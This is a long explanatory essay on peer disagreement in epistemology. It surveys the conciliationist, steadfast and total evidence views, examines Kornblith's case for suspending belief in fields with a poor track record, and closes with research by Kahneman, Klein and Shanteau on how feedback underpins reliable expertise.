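# Peer disagreement and suspension of belief in fields with poor feedback

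## What peer disagreement is and the main views on how to respond

Peer disagreement is disagreement between people who are about equally likely to be right about the question at hand. For example, two weather forecasters might read the same data and disagree about the weekend, or two equally well-informed economists might disagree about where interest rates are heading. Epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and rational belief) have debated such cases mostly since the mid-2000s. They ask whether you should change your mind, and by how much, when you learn that someone just as capable, who had the same information, reached a different answer from yours.

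An *epistemic peer* is someone about as likely as you to be right on a question, given their evidence, ability and care. If you know from long experience that your sister remembers childhood holidays about as well as you do, she is your peer on the name of the town where the family once stayed (*Disagreement*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018), though she may not be your peer on tax law. Philosophers often use a stricter definition, on which peers share all their evidence and are equals in the abilities they bring to it (Feldman and Warfield, *Disagreement*, 2010), but hardly any real pair would meet it. On the looser definition, strengths and weaknesses can offset each other, so two people can be peers even if one has read more and the other is less biased.

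You can take one of three attitudes toward a claim you have considered. *Belief* is taking it to be true, *disbelief* is taking it to be false, and *suspension of belief* is doing neither. Feldman's *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* describes a detective who has strong evidence that Lefty committed a crime and equally strong evidence that Righty did, and who knows that only one of them can be guilty. She should suspend belief about whether Lefty did it. She had no view about him before she opened the file either, but that was not suspension, because she had not yet considered the question.

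*Credence* is degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely has a credence of 0.7 in rain. Philosophers often use 0.5 to represent suspension of belief, but this is only a rough approximation. If the detective had a third suspect with equally strong evidence against him, she should still suspend belief about Lefty's guilt, though her credence in it would drop to about a third.

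*Higher-order evidence* is evidence about how well you have judged the evidence, rather than about the subject itself. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines a doctor who works out a patient's dose and then learns that she had earlier taken a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. She has learned nothing new about the patient, but she would be reckless to prescribe the dose without checking it. A peer's disagreement is also higher-order evidence, though usually weaker.

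### The restaurant and the quad

In Christensen's best-known case, five friends finish dinner, settle on a 20% tip and agree to split the total evenly. One does the sum in his head and gets $43 each. Another gets $45. The two have done this for years; they usually agree, and when they have differed, each has been right as often as the other. Tonight neither is unusually tired or has drunk more than the other, and neither felt more or less sure than usual. Christensen thinks the diner who got $43 should now give the two figures roughly equal credence. (He should not settle on $44, which neither calculation supports. The compromise is between degrees of confidence, not between sums of money.)

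Giving two peers' answers roughly equal weight need not mean giving each a probability of one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two students, Danny and Janice, who have often come up with different answers to the same maths problem. In those cases, Janice was right 40% of the time, Danny was right 40% of the time, and both were wrong the other 20%. If they disagree again and Danny has nothing else to go on, he should assign a probability of 0.4 to his answer, 0.4 to hers and 0.2 to both being wrong. A track record can therefore show how much confidence each person's answer deserves, as well as whether the two are peers.

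Christensen argues that a diner in the restaurant case should take account of evidence that he is wrong, even if he did the arithmetic correctly. One objection is that a diner who calculated correctly has no reason to become less confident, since all that matters is what the numbers add up to. Christensen responds by adding diners. Suppose seventeen people at the table, all expert mental calculators, get $45, while one merely competent diner gets $43. The objection applies equally well to the lone dissenter, yet it would be absurd for him to stay as confident as before, even if $43 is right.

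Feldman imagines two people with comparable eyesight, who know each other to be honest, standing at a window overlooking a university quad. One seems to see the dean in the middle of it, where he often is, and the other sees nobody there. Feldman thinks both should suspend belief once they have compared notes, because something weird is going on and neither has any idea which of them has the problem. He is arguing against the idea that you may keep your belief because you have evidence nobody else can have. Peter van Inwagen, a philosopher at Notre Dame, has written that he is inclined to credit himself with some insight that he cannot communicate and that his equally able opponents lack. But both people at the window also have private evidence, an experience that each can describe but not give to the other, so such evidence doesn't favor either belief.

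### Meeting halfway

*Conciliationism* is the view that you should move toward a peer's opinion when you learn that they disagree with you. Its strongest form is the *equal weight view*, which holds that a peer's opinion counts as much as your own. When there are only two peers' opinions to consider, this usually means averaging them. If your credence is c₁ and your peer's is c₂, both of you should move to (c₁ + c₂)/2. *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (Kelly 2011) gives the example of an agnostic with a credence of 0.5 in God's existence who meets an atheist with a credence of 0.1. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.3.

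The best argument for the view starts from what peers should expect before they disagree. Suppose two forecasters with equal records are about to study the same data. Each should think that, if they disagree, either is equally likely to have made the mistake. When they do disagree, each finds his own reasoning convincing, but each knew in advance that he would, so the odds should stay even. Christensen adds an argument from near-peers. Suppose a doctor gives diagnosis A 65% and diagnosis B 35%, her colleague gives the reverse, and long experience has shown the colleague to be very slightly more reliable. The doctor should treat the patient for B, which means moving more than halfway towards her colleague's figures. It would be odd if such a small difference in reliability moved her past the midpoint while equal reliability left her near where she started.

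All this relies on an *independence requirement*, under which you may not discount a peer merely because the peer disagrees with you on the disputed point. The diner cannot argue that the share is $43, so his friend, who got $45, must have made the mistake. Her answer puts his calculation in doubt. Christensen (2014), in *Disagreement and Public Controversy*, contrasts this with a music contest. You are convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel, but the man in the next seat thinks the opposite, and he turns out to be Aksel's father. You may discount his opinion because what you know about parents' bias does not depend on your judgment of the two performances.

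The requirement still lets you stay confident in some disagreements. Suppose the friend had said that each diner owed $450, more than the whole bill. Christensen thinks you could keep nearly all your confidence that she is wrong, because you have compared the figure with the total and she almost certainly has not. That check goes wrong far less often than mental arithmetic does. The difference is a fact about how the two of you reasoned, and it would count just as much against your answer if you had said $450.

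Kelly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, raises a harder case, in which you meet someone who denies that the Holocaust happened. If you must set aside all your reasons for believing that it did, you seem to have no grounds left for discounting his view. Christensen's 2014 wording partly avoids this problem. On that wording, you should moderate your belief to the extent that you have strong independent reason to think the other side is well informed and likely to have reasoned correctly. Lacking a reason to dismiss someone is not enough, and you have no such independent reason to trust a stranger who denies the Holocaust. In *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, Christensen (2011) also argues that some of the difficulties with independence arise for many less conciliatory views, so dropping the requirement would not remove them.

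Other philosophers think peers should often move toward each other's view, but not always halfway. Jennifer Lackey agrees with Christensen about the bill. But she also imagines a colleague who denies that 2 + 2 = 4, and she sees no reason to become less sure that it does. When two people disagree about a claim that obvious, something must be badly wrong with one of them, and you know far more about whether you are awake, sober and serious than about whether your colleague is.

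High initial confidence alone doesn't justify holding firm against a peer, as Christensen shows with a lottery. Each of a million tickets is printed with three numbers that add up to its entry in the draw. You add up the numbers on your friend's ticket and conclude that it lost, which you were already almost certain of. She adds them up and says she has won. Your confidence should fall a lot, because the dispute now turns on mental addition and she is as good at that as you are. Lackey's point about self-knowledge also weakens as more people disagree with you, because you can't seriously suppose that everyone on the other side of a large dispute is drunk or joking.

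### Holding firm, and weighing everything

On the *steadfast view*, you may sometimes keep your opinion unchanged when a peer disagrees. Much of the view's appeal comes from the idea that more than one response to the same evidence can be reasonable. Suppose two people with the same evidence have credences of 0.7 and 0.65, and both knew before they met that either credence was reasonable. It is then unclear why either should change their credence. You can resist this argument by adopting the *uniqueness thesis*, that a body of evidence supports exactly one attitude toward a claim. Kelly thinks the equal weight view needs this strong thesis, but several of the view's defenders disagree.

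Christensen finds uniqueness attractive, the view that a body of evidence justifies at most one opinion on a question, but his case doesn't depend on it. He argues that a doctor who admits her colleague's opposite diagnosis is just as reasonable as her own can hardly order an excruciating treatment based on her own. He also argues that the further apart two opinions are, the less likely it is that both are reasonable. This seems right, and it means that the possibility of both sides being reasonable supports holding firm in small disagreements much better than in the large ones people mostly worry about.

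In 2005, Kelly defended a stronger steadfast view. He argued that if two peers reach opposite conclusions, their opinions cancel out and leave the balance of evidence unchanged, so whoever read the original evidence correctly may keep their conclusion. Christensen's example of the seventeen diners is a response to this argument, which Kelly has since given up.

In 2010 Kelly published his later position, the *total evidence view*, on which what you should believe depends both on the original evidence and on what your peers made of it. His main objection to the equal weight view is that the original evidence stops mattering once peers know each other's opinions. Suppose two people give a hypothesis probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 when the evidence supports only 0.3. If they average their estimates, then on the equal weight view 0.8 is exactly what they should believe, even though both misjudged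 the evidence. Kelly doubts that averaging is enough to make their belief rational.

The views differ most clearly when only one party has made a mistake. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2, and yours is 0.2 while your peer's is 0.8. On the equal weight view, you should both move to 0.5. On Kelly's 2005 view, you should stay at 0.2. On the total evidence view, you should both end up somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5, though Kelly gives no formula for the exact value.

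Defenders of equal weight reply that misleading evidence is still evidence. A logician who makes a subtle error in a proof can reasonably be confident in the result if a capable colleague then approves the proof. Another worry is practical, since people who have misread the evidence may feel just as sure as people who have read it well. Kelly grants this, but holds that someone who reasons well typically has some awareness of doing so, even if it is never perfectly clear to her. That may be a correct account of what rationality consists in, but it is not much help to two people who each feel that they are the one reasoning well.

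The equal weight and total evidence views lead to more similar conclusions as the number of peers grows. Kelly imagines a mathematician who has correctly proved a famous conjecture. She shows the proof to one colleague after another, each judging it independently, and every one of them declares it unsound. She should lose a good deal of confidence, even though the proof is sound. With each further opinion, peers' judgments make up a larger share of her total evidence, until the original evidence counts for almost nothing and the two views support practically the same response. When a dispute divides a whole profession, then, choosing between the views matters less than knowing whether its members are good at finding the right answer.

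### When nobody can check

The diners can redo the sum on a phone, and the two people at the window can walk down into the quad to check. A calculator also settled the diners' earlier disputes, which is how they know they are equally good at splitting bills. Without a calculator, they could not settle tonight's disagreement or know how reliable either of them is.

In some fields that is the normal situation. Christensen points out that philosophy has no equivalent of a calculator to show who has been right before. He still thinks that philosophers have good reason to respect their opponents' education, knowledge of the literature and skill in argument, and that many of them should be much less confident of their controversial views. But training and skill are signs of reliability only if they tend to lead to the truth in that field, which is hard to know without a record. The Stanford Encyclopedia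 of Philosophy suggests treating people as peers whenever you cannot tell who is better placed, much as you would treat two strangers as equally heavy if you could not tell who weighed more. This means trusting them equally, but it doesn't determine how much trust either deserves. Hilary Kornblith, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, thinks you should follow the majority in a field with a record of reliable results and suspend belief in a field without one.

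## Kornblith's argument for following the majority in some fields and suspending belief in others

Hilary Kornblith is an externalist about justification, which means he thinks that whether your belief is justified can depend on facts you are unaware of, such as how reliable your eyesight is. Internalists deny this. Kornblith has argued for externalism for many years and still thinks his arguments are good. But in *Belief in the Face of Controversy* (2010), he concludes that he is not justified in believing it. Internalists are as clever and well informed as he is and have thought about the question for as long, and neither side has an overwhelming majority. He says he came to this conclusion very reluctantly, since it applies to most of his other philosophical opinions and to everyone else's.

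Kornblith accepts that the two diners and the two people looking out at the quad should suspend belief, but only until they have checked. People agree about nearly all arithmetic and nearly everything they see, so these rare disputes give nobody a reason to doubt arithmetic or eyesight in general. Philosophers who disagree about externalism, however, have already been over the arguments many times, and asking a third person won't help, because there are plenty of people on each side. If these philosophers suspend belief, they will probably have to do so for years, and about most of their subject.

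### The argument in steps

Kornblith doesn't number his premises, but his argument is roughly this:

1. If a field has a long record of reliable results, its experts' opinions are evidence about the questions they study.
2. In such a field, everyone should therefore accept what an overwhelming majority of experts accept, and suspend belief when the experts are closely divided. This applies to the experts themselves, including those who find the minority's arguments more convincing.
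3. If a field has no record of success, nobody has good reason to trust its experts' judgment on disputed questions, and the experts have no good reason to trust their own. Everyone should suspend belief about those questions.
4. Philosophers are closely divided about externalism and many other questions outside the formal parts of their subject, such as logic and decision theory.
5. Outside those formal parts, philosophy either has a record of reliable results or has none.
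6. So everyone should suspend belief about these questions.

Kornblith thinks philosophy has a poor record, but having a higher opinion of its record isn't enough to avoid his conclusion. If philosophers are reliable, a close division among them is a good reason to suspend belief, and if they aren't, neither side's opinion is worth much. Experts also disagree about whether philosophers have started making real progress on particular questions, so Kornblith thinks he should suspend belief about that too, though he admits he is sometimes tempted to think they have on a particular question.

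Kornblith's choice between a good record and none is too simple, since a field's record could also be middling. Even a middling record wouldn't justify belief in externalism, because a close division among moderately reliable experts is still a reason to suspend belief. But the argument has a gap, because Kornblith doesn't say how far you should trust a clear majority in a field with a middling record.

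Kornblith's rule about following the majority assumes that you have no new argument. If you have found one that the other experts haven't considered, they reached their agreement without assessing it, and Kornblith leaves open how confident you should be. This exception no longer applies once they have read the argument and remained unconvinced.

You may also reject a consensus if you have independent reason to think that many of the experts have gone wrong. Kornblith imagines that kidnappers have forced a large part of a profession to express certain views at gunpoint. You could then ignore what the victims said, though you would still have to listen to any experts the kidnappers had missed. Bias can also be a good reason to discount someone, as it was with Aksel's father. But Kornblith thinks that experts who reject a consensus rarely, if ever, have independent evidence of coercion or bias.

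### Robust and fragile agreement

One of Kornblith's main examples is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice that Robert Nozick presented in 1969. A predictor who is almost always right offers you two boxes. One is transparent and contains $1,000. The other is opaque, and the predictor has put $1 million in it if he expected you to take only that box, and nothing if he expected you to take both. One-boxers point out that people who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with $1 million. Two-boxers reply that the money is already either there or not, and either way you get $1,000 more by taking both.

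Nozick found that people divided almost evenly and that many of them thought the other half was just being silly. By 2005, Kelly believed that decades of debate had moved opinion significantly towards taking both boxes. Kornblith treats this emerging consensus as strong evidence that two-boxing is correct. (Later surveys of philosophers found them more divided than this suggests.)

Kornblith trusts agreement in decision theory because of how opinion has developed there and in similar fields. In mathematics, logic and probability theory, people's early intuitions are often badly wrong. At the end of the nineteenth century, some logic textbooks still defended the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a fair coin is more likely to land tails after a run of heads. As these theories advance, experts learn which intuitions and kinds of argument they can trust, and their opinions tend to converge.

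Fashion experts also agree with each other, for example about how wide the lapels on a suit should be. But today's consensus differs from that of ten years ago, which differed from that of the 1930s, and nothing suggests that these changes are bringing the experts closer to the correct width.

Kornblith contrasts this with the reception of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that no consistent set of axioms that a computer could list is enough to prove every truth of arithmetic. We can easily imagine that Gödel never found his proof, or that someone else found it first. It is much harder to imagine that he published the same proof and mathematicians came to agree that it was mistaken, because they would have to be so incompetent that the whole history of mathematics would have gone differently.

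A *robust consensus*, such as mathematicians' agreement about Gödel's proof, would change only if the arguments, the evidence or the experts' competence changed. A *fragile consensus*, such as tailors' agreement about lapels, could easily have been different even if all of those had stayed the same. You can't observe what experts would have thought in other circumstances, so you have to judge robustness from the field's history. If people in a field disagree, study the question intensively and then settle on an answer that lasts, the arguments probably persuaded them.

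If all the experts in a field start from the same false assumption, they may respond carefully to every argument and still agree on a false conclusion, so robust agreement can't replace a record of reliable results. In a field that has such a record, robustness helps explain why you should expect the next consensus to be right as well.

### Whether only the arguments matter

In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), which set out his early steadfast view, Kelly argues that you should give no weight to how many experts hold each opinion. He imagines a tyrant who has killed everyone who would have disagreed with some claim. The lack of disagreement is then no reason to believe the claim, so actual dissent can't always matter more than possible dissent. But you needn't worry about every possible dissenter, since some would be insane. Kelly thinks possible dissent should trouble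 you only if the dissenters would have good reasons. You can assess those reasons yourself whether or not anyone accepts them, so he concludes that the disagreement itself adds nothing to them.

Kelly applies this to a student of Newcomb's problem. Let's suppose that half of the people she meets in our world are one-boxers. In another possible world, the arguments are the same, but everyone who has studied the problem happens to find the case for one-boxing more convincing, for no deeper reason. Kelly very much doubts that she should reach different conclusions in the two worlds. Even in the unanimous world, she could reflect that equally able people might have accepted the arguments for taking both boxes.

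Kelly thinks philosophers already follow this policy when they discuss skepticism. He knows of no contemporary philosopher who really believes that she can't know whether anyone else has a mind. But philosophers still look for a mistake in the arguments for this sort of skepticism, rather than treating the lack of believers as an objection to them.

Kornblith agrees that philosophers behave this way. In journal articles, they don't admit that an opponent's argument looks sound and then declare a tie because they are the opponent's peer and don't believe the conclusion. But he thinks this is because a field makes progress by discussing arguments. What you should do to advance a debate is a separate question from what you should believe while it continues.

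Kornblith's argument about belief starts with the restaurant case. The two diners have a problem as soon as they hear each other's totals, before either has given any reasons. If a peer's answer matters before you know her reasons, it would be strange for it to stop mattering once she explains them. After both sides have set out their arguments, they usually still disagree about which ones are good, and as peers they are about equally good at judging them.

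The distinction between robust and fragile agreement resolves the case of Kelly's student. The agreement in her unanimous world is fragile, because the same arguments could just as easily have left people evenly split. If she knows this, she should give it no more weight than the agreement that the tyrant produced. Agreement among real mathematicians is robust, because the same proof would convince nearly all of them in nearly any realistic version of history, so the student learns something about the proof from their agreement.

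This seems a good answer. A thermometer that reads 30°C might have been broken and read 20°C, but that is no reason to ignore its reading. If the thermometer usually responds to the temperature, the reading is evidence about the weather. Kornblith treats experts in a field with a good record in much the same way.

Kelly also worries that counting a peer's opinion means counting the same evidence twice. Insurers charge teenage drivers more because teenagers as a group drive more recklessly. If an insurer knew exactly how recklessly a particular teenager drove, her age would no longer be relevant. Similarly, once you have seen all the evidence on which a peer based her belief, her belief might tell you nothing more. Kelly doesn't consider this decisive, and the cases differ because the insurer knows how the teenager drives, whereas you have only your own assessment of what a complicated body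 of evidence supports. That assessment could be mistaken, and your peer's assessment is a check on it.

### Experts who hold out

Kornblith argues that a mathematician who is outnumbered by other mathematicians should defer to them. This is more demanding than the claim, which most people accept, that a student should usually defer to mathematicians. He compares the outnumbered mathematician to Christensen's lone diner, whose total differs from the one that seventeen others got. Dissenters are sometimes right, but mathematicians and scientists as communities have been reliable for so long that it would be unwise to bet on a dissenter against an overwhelming majority, and Kornblith thinks the dissenter should recognize this too.

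Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, shows what is wrong with rejecting the majority view because you have studied the arguments and think it is mistaken. Suppose you and a friend watch a long series of horse races and each judge which horse won, but never learn the results. You start out thinking that you are equally good judges. If you could be 70% confident of being right whenever you disagreed, then after 100 disagreements you would expect to have been right in about 70 of them. You would then be very confident that you were the better judge, without having learned the result of a single race. Elga thinks this is absurd, even if you really did judge the races better.

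His argument supports trusting a peer as much as yourself. The case for giving way is even stronger when you admit that the people on the other side are better judges than you. In *Disagreement*, a chapter in the *Routledge Companion to Epistemology*, Bryan Frances (2010) imagines that you believe a claim and then discover that there are 2,000 experts on the subject, all of whom you consider much more likely than you to be right. If 95% of them firmly reject the claim, and reached that view mostly independently, Frances thinks you should probably give it up. But he thinks it is hardly obvious that you should side with the 95% if the other 5% accept the claim and people generally regard them as better experts.

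Frances is especially interested in people who keep their beliefs when the best experts in philosophy disagree. Some philosophers who are experts on material objects deny that baseballs exist. Others deny that anyone has beliefs, or that fire engines are red. These philosophers know the arguments far better than most of the people who disagree with them. Frances also describes Fred, who knows that expert opinion is firmly against him on some fundamental philosophical claim. Perhaps Fred may keep his belief, because greater expertise doesn't count for much when no empirical investigation could settle the question.

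Kornblith would agree that Fred has less reason to defer to philosophers if they have no record of getting such questions right. But Fred has no record of getting them right either. As Kornblith puts it, the lack of progress in philosophy does little to help anyone who wants to hold an opinion "one way or the other".

### Ann, Beth and Zena

Elga accepts the equal weight view, but he denies that it requires suspending belief about most controversial questions. He thinks you have fewer peers on those questions than you might suppose. His example is Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and whether rights are an important part of ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these.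 So even when Ann sets aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't think Beth is as likely as she is to be right about it, and she has no reason to give Beth's view equal weight.

An obvious objection is that Ann is still begging the question, since Beth also disputes her opinions about souls and rights. Perhaps Ann should set aside the whole group of issues before asking how reliable Beth seems. Elga replies that the question would then have no answer. You can sensibly ask what you would think of Jennifer Lopez if you ignored everything you had read in the tabloids, but not what you would think of her if you ignored the fact that humans have bodies, because too many of your other beliefs depend on that fact. Ann's moral opinions are connected in the same way. She can't rely on Beth's skill at mathematics or film criticism instead, because her own ideas about which skills make someone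 good at ethics are also part of her moral outlook.

Kornblith thinks Elga exaggerates how much Ann and Beth disagree. He adds a third woman, Zena, who is a homicidal sociopath. She disagrees with both of them about practically every moral question, so once they set aside the questions in dispute, they have nothing left on which to judge her and can dismiss her opinions. But Ann, a typical pro-choice Democrat, and Beth, a typical pro-life Republican, consider each other decent and thoughtful people whose judgment they trust on a wide range of moral questions. Kornblith says they can regard each other as peers on that basis and should suspend belief about abortion. He views internalists the same way. They disagree with him about a lot but agree with him about which positions are worth taking seriously and what counts as evidence for them.

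Kornblith's reply to Elga is weaker than his answer to Kelly. The example of Zena shows that Ann has more reason to trust Beth than to trust a sociopath, but it takes much more than that to make Beth her peer on abortion. Two students who agree about all the easy questions on a test may still differ greatly in how well they do on the hardest one. Elga also concedes that if Ann and Beth share much of their moral outlook, Ann may have to count Beth as a peer or nearly one and give her view significant weight. He thinks this is true of only a small portion of the disagreements about hotly disputed matters. He and Kornblith therefore differ largely over how much real opponents agree, and how relevant that agreement is to the question that divides them. An invented example can't settle this, whereas Kornblith's answer to Kelly doesn't depend on any such estimate.

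Kornblith's reply is more convincing for philosophy than for politics. Christensen observes that his opponents on one philosophical question are often his allies on another, so he can't reasonably think that he belongs to a group of unusually smart or honest philosophers. Ann can more easily tell herself something like that, because she and Beth disagree on many connected questions. Christensen also accepts that some people share too little common ground with him for their disagreement to trouble him, such as those who deny evolution because they think that certain ancient texts overrule science.

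Even if Elga is right about Ann and Beth, it is not clear that Ann may keep her belief. Elga argues that she has no neutral way of judging Beth's reliability, but she has no neutral way of judging her own on these questions either. Elga and Christensen both think that Ann needs grounds for trusting Beth's opinion before it can count against her own. Kornblith thinks that when a field has no record of success, Ann also lacks grounds for trusting her own opinion.

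### When a field has no record

Kornblith doesn't give enough support for the claim that you should suspend belief about a field's disputed questions if the field has no record of success. A method may be reliable even if nobody has shown that it is. If you could trust only methods you had checked independently, you couldn't trust eyesight or memory, because you can't test either without relying on one or the other. Kornblith doesn't want that sort of general skepticism, so he needs a reason to distrust philosophical argument that isn't also a reason to distrust eyesight.

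Christensen points out that persistent disagreement can show that a group's methods aren't generally reliable, even when nobody can check which individual answers are right. If philosophers divide evenly between two incompatible answers, at most half of them are right, and if they divide evenly among three, at most a third are. People looking at the same quad nearly always report the same thing, so they have no such reason to doubt their eyesight. A philosopher could still claim to be one of the few who usually get things right, but she would need a reason other than her confidence in the arguments her colleagues reject.

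The claim is also more plausible if it covers only beliefs that depend on the methods whose record is in doubt. Without that restriction, it would require suspending belief about whether baseballs exist, since philosophers dispute this and philosophy has a poor record. Most people believe in baseballs because they have seen and held them. Philosophy's poor record is a reason to be unsure which arguments about baseballs are sound, but it is a much weaker reason to doubt a belief that has a more reliable source. Belief in externalism rests almost entirely on philosophical argument, so the restricted claim still applies to it.

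When philosophers hire a colleague, they ignore whether the candidate's philosophical views are true. The philosopher David Lewis thought that they were keeping to a tacit treaty that helps knowledge to advance. Kornblith thinks a better explanation is that philosophers are vaguely aware of how little support their own opinions on disputed questions have.

### Applying the rule to itself

Kornblith's argument is itself non-formal philosophy, and able philosophers reject it. So if it is sound, it seems that nobody should believe its conclusion. Conciliationists in general have the same problem. Weatherson, in *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*, points out that Kelly and Ralph Wedgwood reject the equal weight view and seem to be the peers of the philosophers who defend it.

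Kelly's early view doesn't have this problem. He admits he finds it unsettling that many of his peers reject his thesis, but according to the thesis, that is no reason to give it up. He doesn't claim much credit for this consistency, because he would also be consistent if he gave in to the pressure and changed his mind. He would then believe that other people's disagreement was a good reason to have done so.

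A claim can be true even if nobody is currently justified in believing it, so the objection doesn't yet show that Kornblith is wrong. *Epistemic Modesty Defended* (Christensen 2013) gives a numerical example of a worse problem. Suppose you have a credence of 0.9 in internalism after studying the arguments, and conciliationism requires you to lower it to 0.52 because so many good philosophers disagree. You then notice that good philosophers also disagree about conciliationism, so you become less confident in it too. But if you now doubt that disagreement matters so much, you apparently shouldn't have lowered your credence all the way to 0.52, so following conciliationism seems to require you to violate it.

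You could try to compromise between the two views of disagreement, but this has strange results. Christensen describes Connie, who is almost certain of conciliationism until she meets Steadman, a peer who is just as sure of the steadfast view. As a good conciliationist, she lowers her credence to 0.5. But on the steadfast view, she should have stayed near 1. Since she now takes both views equally seriously, she moves to about 0.75. That makes her lean towards conciliationism again, so she has to move back down, to about 0.62, and so on. If *c* is her credence in conciliationism, she can stop only when

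*c* = 0.5*c* + 1(1 − *c*),

which gives *c* = 2/3. It is an odd place to stop, because each part of the calculation works backwards. The more probable she thinks conciliationism is, the more weight she puts on the lower figure.

Elga (2010), in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, thinks the contradiction refutes any view on which you should give ground to peers about everything. He proposes that you hold firm about how to respond to disagreement and give ground about other subjects. To show that this exception isn't arbitrary, he imagines that *Consumer Reports*, which rates toasters and cars, also rates consumer magazines and always puts itself first. A reader complains that the editors have dropped their usual standards. Elga thinks the editors have a good answer, which is that they can't consistently recommend their own ratings while saying that a magazine with contrary ratings is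 better.

This explains why the editors must put their magazine first, but it gives readers little reason to trust the magazine. Christensen makes a similar criticism of Elga's proposal. Someone who adopts it must be completely certain of one disputed philosophical view while admitting that he often makes mistakes about others. He has no reason to think that he is especially good at this topic, or that he is the one who got lucky. He is much like a diner who won't reconsider his sum because he is sure he did it correctly.

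Christensen also shows that the objection applies to far more than conciliationism. Suppose you think about a complex question for ten minutes and reach a conclusion. You then learn that many people, most of them smarter than you, have thought about it carefully and at length, and have all independently reached the opposite conclusion. Surely you should become less confident. But if those people also rejected the principle that you should become less confident in such cases, you would face the same contradiction. If the objection refutes Kornblith, it also refutes this modest principle, which makes it more likely that the objection is flawed.

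It is less clear what is wrong with it. Christensen reports that Frances doesn't believe his conciliatory principle is true, but follows it as a rule of thumb because he thinks it is close to an important truth. Steadfast philosophers deny that too, so Frances still holds firm on something his peers dispute. Christensen notes that the contradiction also depends on assuming that you should rely on a rule less when you come to doubt it. Without this assumption, you could keep your credence in internalism at 0.52 while doubting the principle that put it there. But conciliationists can't easily drop it, since they think a peer's disagreement matters precisely because doubts about how well you have reasoned should affect what you believe. Christensen sees no way to remove this tension completely, but he thinks giving up modesty altogether would be worse.

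More recent philosophers haven't settled the matter, which is much what Kornblith would expect of a philosophical debate. Dixon (2024) takes the pessimistic side in *No hope for conciliationism*. In *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem*, Gausselin describes a similarly structured problem that he says most existing solutions don't solve.

The objection weakens Kornblith's advice to suspend belief more than his advice to follow the majority. Following an overwhelming majority in mathematics or science has support from outside philosophy, because historians can investigate how often dissenters in those fields have turned out to be right. The advice to suspend belief in fields without such a record rests much more on disputed philosophical argument, so it deserves less confidence. But anyone who rejects it still has to explain why they should trust their own judgment in a field where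 equally able people have disagreed for so long.

### From track record to feedback

Kornblith writes about track records and progress, but he does not discuss feedback or argue that a field earns its track record through it. When he explains why mathematicians deserve trust, he mostly describes how their opinions have changed over time, as they disagree, study the question and come to agree. He says that only a radical skeptic would deny that their agreement is now evidence of truth.

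In mathematics, a history of growing agreement is plausibly a sign that the field gets things right, but opinions in a field can also converge because the winning side trains all the students or because dissenters find other jobs. Mathematicians can check each other's proofs line by line, and scientists can test their theories against observations that don't depend on what anyone hoped. Elga's two friends couldn't tell which of them was the better judge until somebody told them who had won the races. A whole field is in the same position if its members can't find out when they are wrong.

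## What makes feedback good enough to show who is right

A field may lack a track record simply because nobody has checked its experts' judgments against what happened. Nobody had compared political experts' predictions with events on a large scale until the psychologist Philip Tetlock did, though anyone could have. The problem is worse in philosophy, where nobody could check philosophers' views on externalism this way because no event or measurement would show who was right.

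Feedback matters to experts themselves as well as to people who want to know which experts to trust. If you misjudge where a cup is, you knock it over, and small corrections like this throughout the day help keep your judgments of distance accurate. A philosopher who misjudges an argument for externalism gets no such correction. This gives Kornblith the reason he needed for distrusting philosophical argument but not eyesight. It doesn't prove that philosophers are unreliable, since people can be good at something without ever being corrected. But it would be surprising if philosophers had learned to avoid mistakes they never find out about.

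### Regular cues and the chance to learn them

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when you can trust a professional's intuition. They expected to disagree. Klein had studied commanders of firefighting companies, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would go and carried it out if nothing seemed wrong. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting mistaken intuitions, including his own. In the Israeli army in the 1950s, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how well each would do. Figures from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate.

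Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed that intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, which are signs that reliably indicate what will happen or what an action will achieve. The expert must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Such infections have early signs, and the nurses had seen many sick babies. Even an experienced stock trader is in a worse position, because if public information could predict a stock's price, other traders would already have used it and the price would have moved.

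A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. Good poker players lose many hands, but the better bets pay off more often, so players can learn which bets those are.

For evidence about particular professions, Kahneman and Klein turned to *Competence in experts* (1992), a review by the psychologist James Shanteau. Shanteau argued that researchers disagreed about how good experts are because some had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology and others fields such as physics. He found real expertise in astronomers, physicists, mathematicians, chess masters, test pilots, accountants, insurance analysts, photo interpreters, grain inspectors, and judges of livestock and soil. He found poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Philosophers are on neither list.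 The professions with real expertise tended to have predictable outcomes, plenty of experience, good feedback and subject matter that does not change while it is being studied.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they are good at some parts of their work and bad at others. An auditor may be excellent with unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting fraud. Kahneman and Klein think this is normal, and Kahneman thinks it helps explain overconfidence. A financial analyst gets plenty of feedback on short-term judgments and becomes confident for good reason, then feels just as confident about long-term judgments, on which feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. So Kornblith's rule about fields with a good record should be restricted to say that an expert's opinion is evidence about a question if the field has a good record on questions of that kind.

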